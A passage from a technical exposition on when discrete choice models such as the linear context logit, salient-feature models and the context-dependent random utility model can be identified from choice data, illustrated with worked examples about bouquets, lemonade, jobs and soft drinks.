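Once we have the weights in all d + 1 sets, which we number from 0 to d, we subtract those of set 0 from those of every other set. This removes θ:

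θ_(C_k) − θ_(C_0) = A(x_(C_k) − x_(C_0)), for k = 1, …, d

Let M be the matrix whose columns are the d differences between means, and W the matrix whose columns are the corresponding differences between weights. The equations then become W = A M. Because the means are affinely independent, M has an inverse, so A = W M⁻¹ and θ = θ_(C_0) − A x_(C_0). For the florist, M has 3 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so A = W/3.

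The condition allows choice sets to share options. The florist's three sets contain only six different bouquets, three of which appear in two sets each. Adding more choice sets, or more options to these sets, can't undo the result, because it only adds equations.

The second stage of this proof uses the fact that an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) on d-dimensional vectors is determined by its values at d + 1 affinely independent points. The same fact appears in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021), which models the average features of the hotels that Expedia shows someone as an affine function of m characteristics of that person, plus noise. That model is identifiable exactly when the data contain m + 1 people with affinely independent characteristics. The analyst observes both the characteristics and the hotel averages in that model. In a linear context logit, the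 analyst observes each choice set's mean features but has to infer the weights from choices, so the options within each set matter as well.

### When the means lie on a line

Now suppose the florist replaces the third choice set with the bouquets (6, 0), (9, 0) and (6, 3), whose mean is (7, 1). These bouquets also form a triangle, so the florist can recover the weights in this set, which are (−0.2, 0.8). But the florist could have predicted these weights from the first two sets. The three means, (1, 1), (4, 1) and (7, 1), are evenly spaced along a line, so under the model the weights must be evenly spaced too, and the first two are (0.4, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.5). Choices that implied different weights would have shown that the model was wrong, but if the model is right, the new set adds no information about its parameters.

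The mean number of lilies is 1 in all three sets, so the florist cannot separate its effect from the base weights in θ. For any two numbers v₁ and v₂, the florist can subtract them from the two entries of θ and add them to the two entries in the second column of A. The weights in each set then change by (mean number of lilies − 1) × (v₁, v₂), which is zero in every set, so all nine choice probabilities stay the same. For example, v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 0.2 give the following alternative.

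| | Original parameters | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| θ | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.5, 0) |
| Change in weights per unit of mean roses | (−0.1, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1) |
| Change in weights per unit of mean lilies | (0, −0.1) | (0, 0.1) |
| Lily weight at means (1, 1), (4, 1), (7, 1) | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 |
| Lily weight at mean (1, 4) | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The effect of lilies on their own weight has the opposite sign in the alternative parameters. An analyst might read the original value as a similarity effect and the alternative as asymmetric dominance, and could not tell from the data which reading is right. The choice set that the florist dropped would have distinguished them, because the original parameters predict that customers offered that set choose the bouquet with six lilies 0.74 times as often as the one with three, while the alternative parameters predict 4.5 times as often.

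Since v₁ and v₂ can be anything, two of the six dimensions are missing and the rank is 4. The florist could supply the missing dimensions by adding one more triangle of bouquets whose mean is off the line. Two pairs with means off the line would also work, if the bouquets in one pair differ in roses and those in the other differ in lilies.

The general statement is Proposition 4.5:

**A linear context logit with d features is not identifiable unless the data contain d + 1 choice sets with affinely independent mean feature vectors.**

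Tomlinson and Benson prove it by pointing out that infinitely many affine maps agree on fewer than d + 1 affinely independent points. It is also possible to write these maps down. If the condition fails, all the means lie in a flat region with fewer than d dimensions, so there is a non-zero vector a and a number c for which aᵀx_C = c in every choice set. For the florist's line, a = (0, 1) and c = 1. Choose any vector v, and replace A with A + v aᵀ and θ with θ − c v. The weights in each set become

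θ − c v + A x_C + v (aᵀx_C) = θ + A x_C

which is what they were before. The vector v has d entries, so a dataset that fails this condition leaves at least d dimensions of the parameters undetermined.

An experimenter can break the condition by accident. Suppose every choice set in a survey contains one cheap, one mid-priced and one expensive option, always at the same three prices. Price varies within every set, but the mean price never changes, so the experimenter can't estimate how the mean price affects choices. Each price can still appear equally often across the survey, as long as the mean price differs between sets.

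Redundant features also break the condition. Tomlinson and Benson checked 20 real datasets and found that only one fails it, a survey in which people chose between two hypothetical cars. The survey has seven features, so it needs eight affinely independent means, but it has only seven. Three of the features record whether a car is a sedan, an SUV or a hatchback. If every car in the survey is exactly one of these, the three features sum to 1 for every car and therefore for every mean, which would explain the failure.

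### Counting equations

Affine independence of the means requires at least d + 1 choice sets, and many more are necessary if the sets are small. In the exact condition, each option i in a choice set C contributes a vector that combines [x_C; 1] with x_i − x_C. Since [x_C; 1] is the same for every option in the set, the set contributes only as many independent equations as it has independent differences x_i − x_C. At most |C| − 1 of these differences can be independent because they sum to zero, and at most d can be because each has d entries.

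**A choice set C therefore contributes at most the smaller of |C| − 1 and d independent equations, and the total over all the different sets must reach d² + d.**

A pair contributes one equation, and a triple contributes two if there are at least two features. A set of d + 1 options can contribute d equations, and larger sets cannot contribute more. Dividing d² + d by these numbers gives the minimum number of choice sets of each size.

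| Features (d) | Parameters (d² + d) | Pairs | Triples | Sets of d + 1 or more options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 42 | 42 | 21 | 7 |
| 20 | 420 | 420 | 210 | 21 |

These are numbers of *different* choice sets. Showing the same set to more people makes the estimated probabilities more accurate, but it doesn't add an equation.

The usual rule for a plain logit has no limit of d equations per set. In *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments*, Bliemer and Rose (2021) give that rule as S(J − 1) ≥ K, where S is the number of choice sets, J is the number of options in each and K is the number of parameters. In their example, people choose between two laptops and the model has four parameters, so the survey needs at least four choice sets. The rule needs no upper limit per set because all the sets in a plain logit share the same weights, so if one set determines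 them, no more sets are needed.

In a linear context logit, a single choice set determines only the weights that apply in that set, however many options it has. The Expedia data have five features, so the model has 30 parameters, and recovering them all takes at least six different lists of search results. The longest list has 38 hotels and therefore 37 independent log-ratios. If the model is right, all 37 depend on the same five weights, so five suitably chosen log-ratios predict the other 32. Applying the plain rule to this list would wrongly suggest that one search is enough.

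### Is the minimum enough?

The vectors span all d² + d dimensions if the choice sets have d + 1 affinely independent means and cover all d directions in feature space at each mean, because every mean then occurs with every direction. At each mean, the directions can be covered by one choice set with d + 1 affinely independent options, by d pairs that each cover one direction, or, when d is even, by d/2 triples that each cover two. With six features there are seven means, so the totals are 7 large sets, 42 pairs or 21 triples, as in the table.

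The choice sets don't need to be this orderly. Each row of our design matrix is a Kronecker product of two vectors. *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (2023), a paper about neural networks, proves that a square matrix whose columns have this form has full rank with probability 1 if the vectors' entries are drawn independently from continuous distributions. A square matrix has full rank unless its determinant is zero. Here the determinant is a polynomial in the vectors' entries, and a polynomial that is non-zero at even one point is non-zero almost everywhere.

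The result doesn't apply directly here because the last entry of [x_C; 1] is always 1 instead of random, but the argument still works. With d² + d pairs, the design matrix needs only one row per pair, so it is square. Its determinant is non-zero for the orderly arrangement above, so it is also non-zero for random features, with probability 1. The same reasoning applies to the triples in the table.

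This assumes that every choice set has newly drawn options and that the features can take any value in some range. Neither is true in the previous section's example, where the same four restaurants recur across choice sets. Those sets have enough affinely independent means, but the rank is 11 and needs to be 12.

According to Bliemer and Rose, survey designers often use at least two or three times as many choice sets as the rule requires, and they can divide these among respondents so that nobody has to answer all of them. For a linear context logit with six features, doubling the minimum gives 84 pairs, which the designer could split into six questionnaires of 14. The analyst then has to assume that respondents to all six questionnaires share the same parameters.

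Larger choice sets would reduce the number of questions but make each one harder. With 20 features, 21 choice sets could be enough, but each would need at least 21 options, so a respondent would face at least 420 feature values in one question. Bliemer and Rose note that designers typically offer only two options when there are many features. The models with the most parameters therefore tend to be estimated from choice sets that contribute the fewest equations. With fewer features, a compromise is often possible. With six, for example, sets of four options contribute up to three equations each, so the minimum is 14 sets instead of 42 pairs.

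### Spread-out means are not enough

Suppose the florist goes back to the three original means, (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4), but varies only the number of roses within each set.

| Bouquets on offer | Mean feature vector | What the choices determine |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) | (1, 1) | Rose weight, 0.4 |
| (3, 1), (4, 1), (5, 1) | (4, 1) | Rose weight, 0.1 |
| (0, 4), (1, 4), (2, 4) | (1, 4) | Rose weight, 0.4 |

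The means of the three choice sets are affinely independent, so the data meet the necessary condition. There are also enough sets, since three triples could contribute six equations. But the bouquets in each set lie on a line, so each set contributes only one equation, and the rank is 3.

The three equations determine everything about the weight on roses. It is 0.5 at a mean of zero, falls by 0.1 for each additional rose in the mean and doesn't depend on the mean number of lilies. The other three parameters concern the weight on lilies, and the data don't constrain them. Offering more sets of this kind wouldn't help the florist estimate them. The mean number of lilies varies between sets, but this only shows how it affects the weight on *roses*.

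*Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2016) describes two matrix products that help explain the gap between the necessary condition and the exact one. The Kronecker product combines every column of one matrix with every column of the other, and its rank is the product of their ranks. The Khatri-Rao product combines each column only with its counterpart. If a dataset paired every mean with every difference between options, its rank would follow the Kronecker rule. The rank would then be d² + d whenever the means, with the extra 1 attached, span d + 1 dimensions and the differences span d. But real data are like the Khatri-Rao product, because each mean occurs only with the differences inside its own choice set, so those spans don't guarantee a rank of d² + d.

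By the Kronecker rule, the rank still can't exceed the number of affinely independent means times the number of independent differences in the whole dataset. This limit is 3 × 1 = 3 for the rose-only sets and 2 × 2 = 4 for the sets whose means lie on a line, and both datasets reach it. The restaurant dataset's rank is below its limit of 4 × 3 = 12, and only the exact condition detects this shortfall.

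When the options in each choice set differ in just one feature, the exact condition is easy to check by eye. Each feature must vary in d + 1 sets of its own, and the means of those sets must be affinely independent. The florist would need three such sets for roses and three for lilies. Each set can have just two options, so the sufficient condition is stronger than necessary.

Three of the real datasets that Tomlinson and Benson checked have enough affinely independent means but still fail the exact condition.

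| Dataset | Options per set | Affinely independent means | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between cars with four features | 2 | 5 of 5 needed | 16 of 20 needed |
| Judgements of which US congressional district is more compact | 2 | 28 of 28 | 368 of 756 |
| Choices among cars, including alternative-fuel models | up to 6 | 22 of 22 | 449 of 462 |

In the first dataset, most of the shortfall comes from features with only two values, such as whether a car is an SUV (coded as 1 or 0). The SUV weight affects a choice only when exactly one of the two cars is an SUV, and the feature's mean over the pair is then always ½. The analyst therefore can't separate the base weight from the feature's effect on its own weight, because raising that effect by any amount t and lowering the base weight by t/2 changes no choice probability. The same is true of manual transmission and hybrid engines, so these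 three features account for three of the four missing dimensions.

Bliemer and Rose advise that two levels of a feature are enough to estimate a linear effect, which is true in a plain logit. Estimating a feature's effect on its own weight from pairs requires at least three levels, because with only two, every pair that differs on the feature has the same mean. Alternatively, the experimenter can add a third option to the choice sets. The mean is then ⅓ if one of the three cars is an SUV and ⅔ if two are.

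## What can pairwise comparisons alone reveal?

Choices from a pair of options give the analyst only one number, the log-odds, so with d ≥ 2 features they can't determine all the weights in that choice set. Such a pair therefore can't meet the sufficient condition, which requires d + 1 affinely independent options in every set.

Enough varied pairs can still meet the exact condition, even in real data. Tomlinson and Benson found that a six-feature version of the congressional district survey, which consists entirely of pairs, reaches the full rank of 42. But most of the parameters recovered from pairs have a second interpretation in which context plays no role.

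### Splitting the context matrix

The mean of a pair {i, j} is (x_i + x_j)/2, so the log-odds of choosing i over j are

θᵀ(x_i − x_j) + ½ (x_i − x_j)ᵀA(x_i + x_j)

Any square matrix A is the sum of a symmetric matrix S = (A + Aᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric matrix K = (A − Aᵀ)/2. The entries in positions pq and qp are equal in S and negatives of each other in K, so the diagonal of K is zero. The florist's customers care more about lilies when the bouquets on offer have more roses (an effect of 0.1), but the number of lilies doesn't affect how much they care about roses. S contains the average of these two effects, 0.05, in both positions. K contains half their difference, as 0.05 in one position and −0.05 in the other.

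Multiplying out the second term of the log-odds gives

½ [x_iᵀA x_i − x_jᵀA x_j + x_iᵀA x_j − x_jᵀA x_i]

In the first two products, an option is multiplied by itself. K drops out of these, because its entries in positions pq and qp cancel. In the last two products S drops out, because x_iᵀS x_j equals x_jᵀS x_i, while the two K terms add up. What remains is

**log-odds of i over j = [g(x_i) − g(x_j)] + x_iᵀK x_j, where g(x) = θᵀx + ½ xᵀS x**

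The function g scores each option using only its own features. Only the last term depends on how the two options combine.

This form makes it easy to design a set of pairs that determines everything. The florist needs six pairs, five of which include the standard bouquet (0, 0).

| Pair | Log-odds for the first bouquet |
|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 0) | 1.05 |
| (6, 0) and (0, 0) | 1.20 |
| (0, 3) and (0, 0) | 0.15 |
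| (0, 6) and (0, 0) | −0.60 |
| (3, 3) and (0, 0) | 1.65 |
| (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 0.45 |

The standard bouquet has a score of zero and makes the last term vanish, so the first five log-odds are values of g. For three and six roses,

3θ₁ + 4.5 S₁₁ = 1.05

6θ₁ + 18 S₁₁ = 1.20

which gives S₁₁ = −0.1 and θ₁ = 0.5. The next two rows give S₂₂ = −0.1 and θ₂ = 0.2 in the same way. The bouquet with three of each flower scores 1.65, which is 0.45 more than the roses and the lilies score separately. This excess is 9 S₁₂, so S₁₂ = 0.05. Finally, the scores alone predict log-odds of 1.05 − 0.15 = 0.90 for roses over lilies. The actual figure is 0.45, and the shortfall of 0.45 makes K₁₂ = −0.05. Adding S and K returns the florist's original matrix.

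The same plan works for any number of features, d. Each feature needs two comparisons with the standard option, and every two features need one more comparison with the standard option and one with each other. The total is 2d + d(d − 1) = d² + d, which is the minimum number of pairs.

The sixth pair is necessary. Suppose the florist instead tests every new bouquet against the shop's bestseller, whose feature vector is c. The last term of the log-odds is then x_iᵀKc, which is linear in x_i, so a model with a different θ and no K would produce the same choices. The florist therefore can't recover K from comparisons with a fixed baseline, however many bouquets are tested.

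### A context effect or a favourite sweetness?

The café's customers had θ = 0.8 and A = −0.3, meaning that they cared less about sugar when the lemonades on offer were sweeter. With one feature, A is a single number, so K is zero and the log-odds for any pair are a difference between two scores:

g(s) = 0.8s − 0.15s²

This score peaks at about 2.7 spoonfuls above the usual recipe. A context-free logit with this g predicts the same choice as the LCL from every possible pair of lemonades, even though the other lemonade changes how much people value sugar in the LCL, while people in the context-free logit have a favourite sweetness that doesn't depend on the other lemonade.

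**With more features, too, an LCL with a symmetric A is indistinguishable from a context-free logit with quadratic utility if the data contain only pairs.** This is consistent with the identifiability result, which rules out other LCLs but not other kinds of model. The ambiguity covers every diagonal entry of A, because K has zeros there. In pairwise data, a negative diagonal entry could equally reflect a similarity effect or diminishing returns, where each extra unit of the feature is worth less than the one before. A positive entry could reflect asymmetric dominance or increasing returns.

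Many researchers start from the quadratic interpretation. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) studies people who each have an ideal point, an imaginary best option, and prefer whichever item is closer to it. The difference between two squared distances has the same form as g(x_i) − g(x_j). The paper shows that determining the parameters for a single person requires at least d(d+1)/2 + d + 1 different items. With fewer, some non-zero quadratic function takes the same value on every item, so adding it to the utility does not change any comparison.

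An LCL estimated from pairs requires the same minimum number of options, because it includes g. The minimum is six options for two features, which is how many the florist used. It is ten for three features, so pairs drawn from the four restaurants could not have been enough. For 20 features, it is 231.

A third option can separate the two interpretations. Suppose the café offers lemonades with 0, 2 and 4 extra spoonfuls all at once.

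| Extra spoonfuls | Share under the LCL | Share under quadratic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 17% |
| 2 | 32% | 46% |
| 4 | 47% | 37% |

In the LCL, the weight on sugar is the same for all three lemonades (0.2 at a mean of 2), so the sweetest must be the most popular. Under quadratic utility, the most popular is the one nearest the peak.

More generally, suppose the same two options i and j appear in two choice sets C and C′. The log-odds of i over j differ between the sets by

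(x_i − x_j)ᵀA(x_C − x_C′)

Any context-free utility, including a quadratic one, cancels from this difference because it gives i and j the same scores in both sets. The shift therefore depends only on context, and d² shifts in suitably varied directions determine all of A. Adding a third option to a pair moves the mean one third of the way towards that option, so an option far from the pair's midpoint is the most informative, and one exactly at the midpoint gives no information about A.

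Simonson and Tversky's microwave experiment was a test of this kind. The log-odds of choosing the Emerson over the mid-sized Panasonic were 0.28 when those were the only two ovens, and −0.80 when the large Panasonic was also available. A curved utility for size or price would have left the log-odds unchanged.

### Preferences that run in a circle

K is the part of A that no context-free score can replace. The florist's customers, with the same parameters as before, are an example.

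| Pair | Mean feature vector | Weights on roses, lilies | Preferred bouquet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 7) and (10, 12) | (5, 9.5) | (0, −0.25) | (0, 7), 78% |
| (10, 12) and (5, 2) | (7.5, 7) | (−0.25, 0.25) | (10, 12), 78% |
| (5, 2) and (0, 7) | (2.5, 4.5) | (0.25, 0) | (5, 2), 78% |

Each bouquet beats one of the others and loses to the third. In the first pair, lilies are so plentiful that customers would rather have fewer. In the last pair, they want more roses and don't care about lilies. When all three bouquets are offered, the mean is (5, 7) and both weights are zero, so each bouquet gets a third of the customers.

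As with rock, paper and scissors, no set of scores can produce this circle, because the log-odds are 1.25 at every step and sum to 3.75 instead of zero. In an LCL, the sum for three options, going from i to j to k and back to i, is

(x_j − x_i)ᵀK(x_k − x_i)

With two features, its size is twice the off-diagonal entry of K times the area of the triangle that the options form. For these bouquets, the size is 2 × 0.05 × 37.5 = 3.75. If the three bouquets lay on a line, the area would be zero and one fixed score per bouquet would fit all three pairs.

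Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that a single score can reproduce a connected set of pairwise probabilities if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop in the comparison graph. This condition can fail even when preferences are not circular. For example, customers prefer three roses to three lilies, and both to the standard bouquet, but the log-odds around that loop do not sum to zero. Singh and Davidov (2026) explain in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that preferences become circular only when the cyclic part outweighs the part that a score can capture. An analyst who checks only for circular preferences will therefore miss many cases where K is not zero.

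If the analyst fits a single score per item anyway, the result depends on which comparisons people made. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a Bradley-Terry fit brings the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the true ones on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. For the circle of bouquets, comparing each pair equally often gives all three the same score. If the florist shows one pair more often than the other two, the winner of that pair ranks first, so the florist could make any of the three bouquets look like the favourite.

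Some recent reward models for chatbots include a cyclic term of the same form. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) models the log-odds as a difference between two scores plus a product v_iᵀW v_j, where W is antisymmetric and the vectors v are learned from the text of the answers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proves that a product of this kind can match any pattern of pairwise log-odds if the vectors have enough entries. In an LCL, by contrast, the features are given in advance, and K has only d(d − 1)/2 free numbers.

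It is unclear how large the cyclic part usually is. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds between models, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where each model had a single score and only sampling noise produced cycles. The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small. It may not come from context, since the votes pool many people and prompts, and pooling can create cycles even if every individual has a consistent ranking.

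### Features with only two levels

The SUV problem in the car survey, where the feature has the same mean in every pair that differs on it, is an extreme case of the ambiguity between context and curvature. If feature k can only take the values a and b, that mean is (a + b)/2. In the log-odds of choosing the option with b, the parameters θ_k and A_kk then appear only in the term

(b − a) [θ_k + A_kk (a + b)/2]

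Pairs therefore determine the sum θ_k + A_kk (a + b)/2, but not θ_k and A_kk separately. The diagonal entry A_kk is the curvature of the utility g in feature k, and two points are not enough to determine curvature.

Whether pairwise comparisons can recover the base weight θ_k depends on how the analyst codes the SUV feature. With codes of 0 and 1, they can recover neither θ_k nor A_kk, the feature's effect on its own weight. With codes of −1 and 1, the midpoint is zero, so A_kk drops out and the data determine θ_k, though A_kk remains unknown. Standardising the feature to a mean of zero makes θ_k recoverable only if exactly half of the cars are SUVs, because otherwise the midpoint between the two codes isn't zero.

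The other entries in row and column k are unaffected if all combinations of levels are available. For example, pairs that differ on SUV and have varying engine sizes show the effect of engine size on the SUV weight. K is also recoverable, so two-level features can still reveal circular preferences.

Categorical features can cause a greater loss of information. Canal and colleagues give an example in which every item has a 1 for exactly one feature and 0 for all the others, as when each wine comes from one region. If a person's ideal point has the same value for every region, all the wines are equally far from it. The person then chooses each wine in a pair half the time, whatever that value is and however strongly distance affects choice, so we can't recover either from the choices.

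### Comparing only what stands out

An LCL uses d² parameters to describe how context changes the weights. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, propose a model for pairs that uses none. Each feature has a fixed weight w_k, but people compare two options only on the features that stand out. A selection function τ specifies which features these are for each pair, and the log-odds of i over j are

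Σ_{k∈τ(i,j)} w_k (x_ik − x_jk)

If people could consider all the options at once, they would use every feature, and the analyst wants to recover the resulting ranking. Bower and Balzano suggest a rule called top-t, which selects the t features that differ most between the two options in a pair. Because the rule compares the sizes of these differences, the features need to be on comparable scales.

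Suppose people choose between three jobs, rated out of ten on three features.

| Job | Pay | Interest | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose every weight is 0.4 and people compare two options only on the feature with the largest difference. They choose A over B for its pay (77%), B over C for its interest (77%) and C over A for its commute (83%). These preferences form a cycle even though the weights never change. Scored on all three features, C is highest at 6.0, followed by B at 5.6 and A at 5.2.

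Within each pair the log-odds are linear in w, so the argument for the plain logit applies with one change. Write z_ij for the difference x_i − x_j with a zero in place of every feature that τ(i, j) leaves out. Bower and Balzano's Proposition 1 is then:

**The salient feature preference model is identifiable if and only if the vectors z_ij, taken over all pairs, span all d dimensions.**

For the jobs, these vectors are (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 4), so three comparisons are enough to recover the three weights. An LCL with three features would need at least twelve. But comparisons may reveal nothing about a feature's weight even when the feature varies. If commutes differed in every pair but never stood out, the weight on commuting would be unrecoverable.

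Bower and Balzano motivate the model with the survey on the compactness of congressional districts. District A beat district B in 100% of comparisons, B beat C in 67%, and A beat C in 70%. The ranking A, B, C agrees with all three majorities, so there is no cycle, but giving each district a single score cannot reproduce these percentages. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the last two would predict that A beats B only 53% of the time. The proposed explanation is that A's shape differs conspicuously from the other two in how far it is from convex, whereas B and C look so alike that people have to weigh every feature. This would explain why the comparison between B and C follows different rules from the others. It is less clear why A beats B much more often than it beats C, if the same feature stands out in both comparisons and B and C are similar.

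Such patterns were common in the survey. Of the 48 triples of districts that could be checked, 17 violated strong transitivity, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. None of the 48 formed a circle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, so the case for a context-dependent model here rests on the sizes of the probabilities.

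The results on prediction are mixed. On six of seven test sets, the model's district rankings agreed better with people's own rankings than the rankings of a Bradley-Terry model with the same features did. On shoe comparisons, the two models performed about equally well.

Like the LCL, the salient feature model has a concave log-likelihood. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) states that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood can produce circular preferences, but Bower and Balzano reply that the proof covers a class of models that excludes theirs. The florist's bouquets show that the LCL must also lie outside that class.

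### How far from unidentifiable?

A set of pairs either meets the span condition or doesn't, but Bower and Balzano also derive a number, λ, that measures how far the set is from failing it. For any unit vector v in the space of weights, the average of (z_ijᵀv)² over all pairs is large if changing the weights along v would noticeably change the log-odds. λ is the smallest such average over all v, which equals the smallest eigenvalue of the average of z_ij z_ijᵀ. It is positive exactly when the model is identifiable.

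For m randomly drawn comparisons, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the estimated and true weights is at most a constant times

(eᵇ/λ) √[(β²d + β√d) log(4d/δ) / m]

where b is the largest absolute log-odds of any pair and β is the largest difference on any compared feature. The result requires λ > 0 and a minimum number of comparisons, which also rises as λ falls. The factor eᵇ reflects the difficulty of estimating log-odds from probabilities close to 0 or 1, where a tiny error in the probability is a large error in the log-odds.

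If λ halves with everything else fixed, the bound on the error doubles, and returning it to its original value takes four times as many comparisons. The bound limits the error but doesn't predict it. In simulations with 10 features and 100 items, the actual errors were smaller than the bound, but as the number of comparisons grew, they eventually fell at about the same rate as the bound.

Selecting few features tends to reduce λ. If people use only one feature in each comparison, then in the best case each feature is used in 1/d of the pairs, so λ is of order 1/d. Bower and Balzano calculate that the number of comparisons sufficient for a given accuracy then grows roughly as d² log d. It would grow as d log d if λ and the other quantities in the bound didn't depend on d. If a feature rarely stands out, even more comparisons are needed, because few of them carry any information about its weight.

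### When the analyst doesn't know what people compared

All of these results assume that the analyst knows τ. In their experiments, Bower and Balzano assumed the top-t rule and chose the t that best predicted held-out data. They left learning τ to future work.

A wrong assumption about τ can reverse the conclusions. Suppose the analyst believes that people compare pay and interest when choosing between A and B or between B and C, but only the commute when choosing between C and A. The observed log-odds of 1.2, 1.2 and 1.6 then give these equations:

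3w₁ − 2w₂ = 1.2

−2w₁ + 3w₂ = 1.2

4w₃ = 1.6

The solution is 1.2 for pay, 1.2 for interest and 0.4 for the commute. It fits all three probabilities exactly, as the true weights do, and it is also unique because the vectors span three dimensions. But it gives job A the highest score and job C the lowest, which reverses the true ranking. The second assumption also makes λ ⅓ instead of 3, so an analyst who made it would need many more comparisons to estimate the weights precisely.

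More comparisons could help in principle. If people either use a feature fully or ignore it, d features allow 2^d − 1 possible selections for each pair. With exact probabilities, wrong weights will usually fail to match the probability for at least one pair, whichever features are selected. In practice, the probabilities are only estimates. The 27 features in the district data allow more than 134 million selections per pair, so a great many wrong weights would come very close to any estimated probability.

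Assuming that each person ignores the same features every time reduces the possibilities. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) takes this approach, dividing people into classes with different weights and estimating the size of each class from their choices. It classified about 23% of people as indifferent to waiting times. This figure is open to doubt because the model did not allow anyone to like waiting, which may have pushed some weights to exactly zero. The model also cannot represent someone who notices the commute in one pair and overlooks it in the next.

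The closest later work that lets attention vary by pair without assuming the analyst knows how is Xing's. It does not select features. Instead, the log-odds of i over j are

η_ij + β_ij (R_i − R_j)

where R_i is the value that a person would assign to option i after careful thought, β_ij ≥ 0 is the attention paid to the pair, and η_ij is a default tendency, such as picking the answer that appears first. A 50% split may mean that two options are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that people failed to notice.

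Xing proves that pairwise choices cannot separate values, attention and defaults. For any values R and any levels of attention, some defaults reproduce the data exactly. If defaults are ruled out, any R that ranks the majority's choice higher in every pair still fits the data for some levels of attention. The analyst can then learn which of two options is better, but not by how much.

An analyst who ignores variation in attention can get even the ranking of the options wrong. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Because attention varies, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority chooses the better option in every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A because B beats C so often. More data of the same kind would make the analyst more confident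 in the wrong ranking. Xing suggests measuring attention more directly, and uses data from a perceptual task to illustrate how response times and eye movements can provide information that the choices lack.

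## What changes when items have no described features?

The linear context logit needs a list of features for every option, which often doesn't exist. A shop may sell Pepsi, Coke, 7-Up and Sprite without having numbers that describe how they differ. *DeepHalo* uses an imaginary market for these drinks that Batsell and Polking had used in 1985. In this market, customers first decide between a cola and a non-cola. They almost always choose Pepsi over Coke, and usually 7-Up over Sprite.

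| Drinks on offer | Pepsi | Coke | 7-Up | Sprite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepsi, Coke | 98% | 2% | – | – |
| Pepsi, 7-Up | 50% | – | 50% | – |
| Pepsi, Sprite | 50% | – | – | 50% |
| Coke, 7-Up | – | 50% | 50% | – |
| Coke, Sprite | – | 50% | – | 50% |
| 7-Up, Sprite | – | – | 90% | 10% |
| Pepsi, Coke, 7-Up | 49% | 1% | 50% | – |
| Pepsi, Coke, Sprite | 49% | 1% | – | 50% |
| Pepsi, 7-Up, Sprite | 50% | – | 45% | 5% |
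| Coke, 7-Up, Sprite | – | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| All four | 49% | 1% | 45% | 5% |

Coke and 7-Up are equally popular when they are the only options, but when Pepsi is also available, 7-Up outsells Coke by 50 to 1. This is a severe violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Because the items have no described features, a model of this market has to represent the effect of Pepsi itself.

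### A separate utility for every choice set

The most general model is the universal logit, which gives each option a separate utility u(i | C) in every choice set C. It can match any choice probabilities, but choices from one set give no information about choices from another. Each set C needs |C| − 1 free parameters. Summed over all sets of two or more options, that makes 17 parameters for the four drinks and (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 for n options.

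Batsell and Polking found a way to sort these parameters by how many other options they involve. Seshadri and colleagues write their version of the expansion as

u(i | C) = v(i) + Σ_j v(i | {j}) + Σ_{j,k} v(i | {j, k}) + …

where the sums run over the other options in C. The first term is the utility that option i has regardless of context. The next terms are pairwise effects, such as the effect of Pepsi on Coke. The terms after those are for two other options acting together. They would be needed if Pepsi did more damage to Coke when Sprite was also on the shelf.

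Without further rules, the same behaviour has many expansions. For example, adding 1 to the utility of every other drink whenever Pepsi is on offer gives the same choice probabilities as subtracting 1 from Pepsi's own utility, because Pepsi's utility only matters when Pepsi is on offer. Seshadri and colleagues therefore require the terms v(i | B) for each group B to sum to zero over all the options i outside B, so that every pattern of choice probabilities has exactly one expansion.

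The number of free parameters depends on where the expansion stops.

| Options | No context effects | Pairwise effects | Effects of up to two other options | All effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| 10 | 9 | 89 | 404 | 4,097 |
| 20 | 19 | 379 | 3,609 | 9,437,185 |

Stopping after the first term gives the plain logit, and adding only the pairwise effects gives the simplest model in this series that allows context effects.

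### Keeping only the pairwise effects

That model is the context-dependent random utility model (CDM). Seshadri and colleagues simplify it by merging the first two kinds of term into one number for each ordered pair of options,

u_ik = v(i | {k}) − v(k)

Adding up u_ik over the other options k in a choice set gives v(i) plus all the pairwise effects on i, minus the sum of v(k) over the whole set. That last sum is the same for every option in the set, so it cancels out of the choice probabilities, which are

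Pr(i, C) = exp(Σ_{k∈C, k≠i} u_ik) / Σ_{j∈C} exp(Σ_{k∈C, k≠j} u_jk)

The number u_ik is how much the presence of option k adds to the utility of option i. There are n(n − 1) of these numbers. Adding the same constant to all of them raises every utility in a set equally, so the CDM has n(n − 1) − 1 free parameters.

The model is easiest to understand through the log-odds of choosing i over j:

**log-odds of i over j in C = (u_ij − u_ji) + Σ_{k∈C, k≠i,j} (u_ik − u_jk)**

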